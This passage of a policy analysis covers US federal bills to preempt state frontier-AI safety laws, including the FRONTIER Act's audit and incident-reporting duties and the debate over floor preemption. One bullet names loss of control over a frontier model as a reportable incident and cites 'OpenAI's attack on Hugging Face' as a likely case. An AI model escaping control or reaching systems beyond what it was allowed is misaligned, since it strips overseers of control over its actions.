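It was hard to tell which powers states would lose and which they would keep. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the draft preserved state authority over activities at or after a model's deployment. Developers publish SB 53's transparency reports when they deploy a model, so that requirement might have survived, but the law's frameworks probably would not have. A group of 203 state lawmakers warned that the industry would use the provision to attack state laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reports that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

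Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, entered the House on 23 July. Its definitions closely follow SB 53's, but several of its duties go further:

- A developer's loss of control over a frontier model, or unauthorised access to its weights, counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would probably have qualified.
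- Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their frameworks.
- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years also face assessments by licensed outside organisations. The assessors judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.
- State attorneys general can opt in to receive reports.

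The bill is closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53 because it includes audits and an outside standard of acceptable risk. Oddly, a Republican from California sponsored it less than two years after Newsom rejected SB 1047 as the wrong approach.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", which suggests that the bar would have reached SB 53 even though it was already in force. Developers would have had at least a year to write their federal frameworks, so unless Congress also delayed the preemption, neither state nor federal rules might have applied for a time.

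Trahan changed course on 19 November, after her party had won the midterm elections. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she released a summary, but not the full text, of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would survive. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January, it will have to start again with a new one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the next Congress. Both figures are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto, so a federal floor would still need Trump's signature or considerable Republican support.

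### Voluntary promises and calls for regulation

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 did not fill the gap, because a company can abandon the reviews it promised without breaking a law. The accord also left every state duty in place. SB 53 may make the accord slightly more useful, because the act forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If a company falsely claimed to have carried out a safety review, California might be able to penalise it for the claim, though not for skipping the review.

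Many developers say they want federal rules. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure and third-party auditing already had support from both the large companies and safety advocates. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), policy analysts said big technology firms were increasingly lobbying for federal standards that would preempt state laws. A company risks very little by calling for regulation while Congress is deadlocked. Such a call would be more convincing from a company that accepted federal duties without demanding an end to state ones.

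The main federal developments since Newsom signed SB 53 compare as follows.

| Federal development | Does it supply a duty for frontier developers? | Does it remove duties under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of December 2025 | No | No, although it directs agencies to try |
| White House framework of March 2026 | No | No, but it asks Congress to |
| FTC's proposed statement | No | No |
| Great American AI Act draft | It would have, for three years | It would have removed at least some, for three years |
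| FRONTIER Act as introduced | It would | Probably |
| FRONTIER Act with a federal floor | It would | Only where the state rule is weaker |
| White House accord of September 2026 | No, only promises | No |
| Developers' calls for federal rules | No | No |

By the end of November 2026 none of these developments had replaced the reporting duty that Trump ended in January 2025.

### The case for a single national standard

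A company trains a frontier model once and releases it across the country, so it cannot easily run a different safety programme for each state. In practice, the strictest state decides how everyone's models are built, although most of the people affected never voted for its legislators. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI. After a serious incident, the same few engineers might have to contain the damage while preparing reports for several governments with different deadlines and definitions. Federal officials also have classified intelligence and national reach that states lack. Each new state law makes a common standard harder to agree on.

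The argument is strongest when its supporters pair preemption with a federal standard. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a draft statute that combines transparency for frontier systems with a three-year "learning period" meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Ball accepted that ungoverned AI could amplify recklessness and malice. On this view, California should welcome a federal law that does what SB 53 does for every American, even if the state must give up its own.

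The industry's figures support the case for preemption less than they appear to. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law, but very few of them concerned catastrophic risk from frontier models. Its economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

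Public Citizen, a consumer group, responded to Trump's campaign in November 2025 by arguing that preemption would take safety powers away from the states "without putting any federal guardrails in place". That would recreate the gap, and this time the states could not fill it. The objection is decisive against the defence-bill proposal and the White House framework, but it does not apply in the same way to Ball's draft or the FRONTIER Act, which contain federal duties.

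Federal duties depend on an administration willing to enforce them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would write the regulations and license the outside assessors. A president who disliked the act could leave the post empty or let the deadlines pass, and if Congress had displaced the state laws, states could not enforce them instead. The halt to CAISI's public reports in 2026 shows how quickly a federal safety programme can change when the White House wants it to. Federal rules that set only a minimum standard would reduce this danger by leaving stronger state laws in force.

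A floor would also leave developers with more than one set of rules, and somebody would have to decide which state laws are more protective. That could be difficult even for incident reports. If California adopted a 48-hour deadline but kept its narrow definition of an incident, and a federal law allowed 72 hours but covered every loss of control, each law would be stricter in one respect. Comparing them clause by clause would preserve the shorter deadline and the broader definition, but companies would have to follow a mixture of the two laws. Cal OES makes that comparison under SB 53's designation clause, whereas the courts or a federal agency would probably make it under a federal floor.
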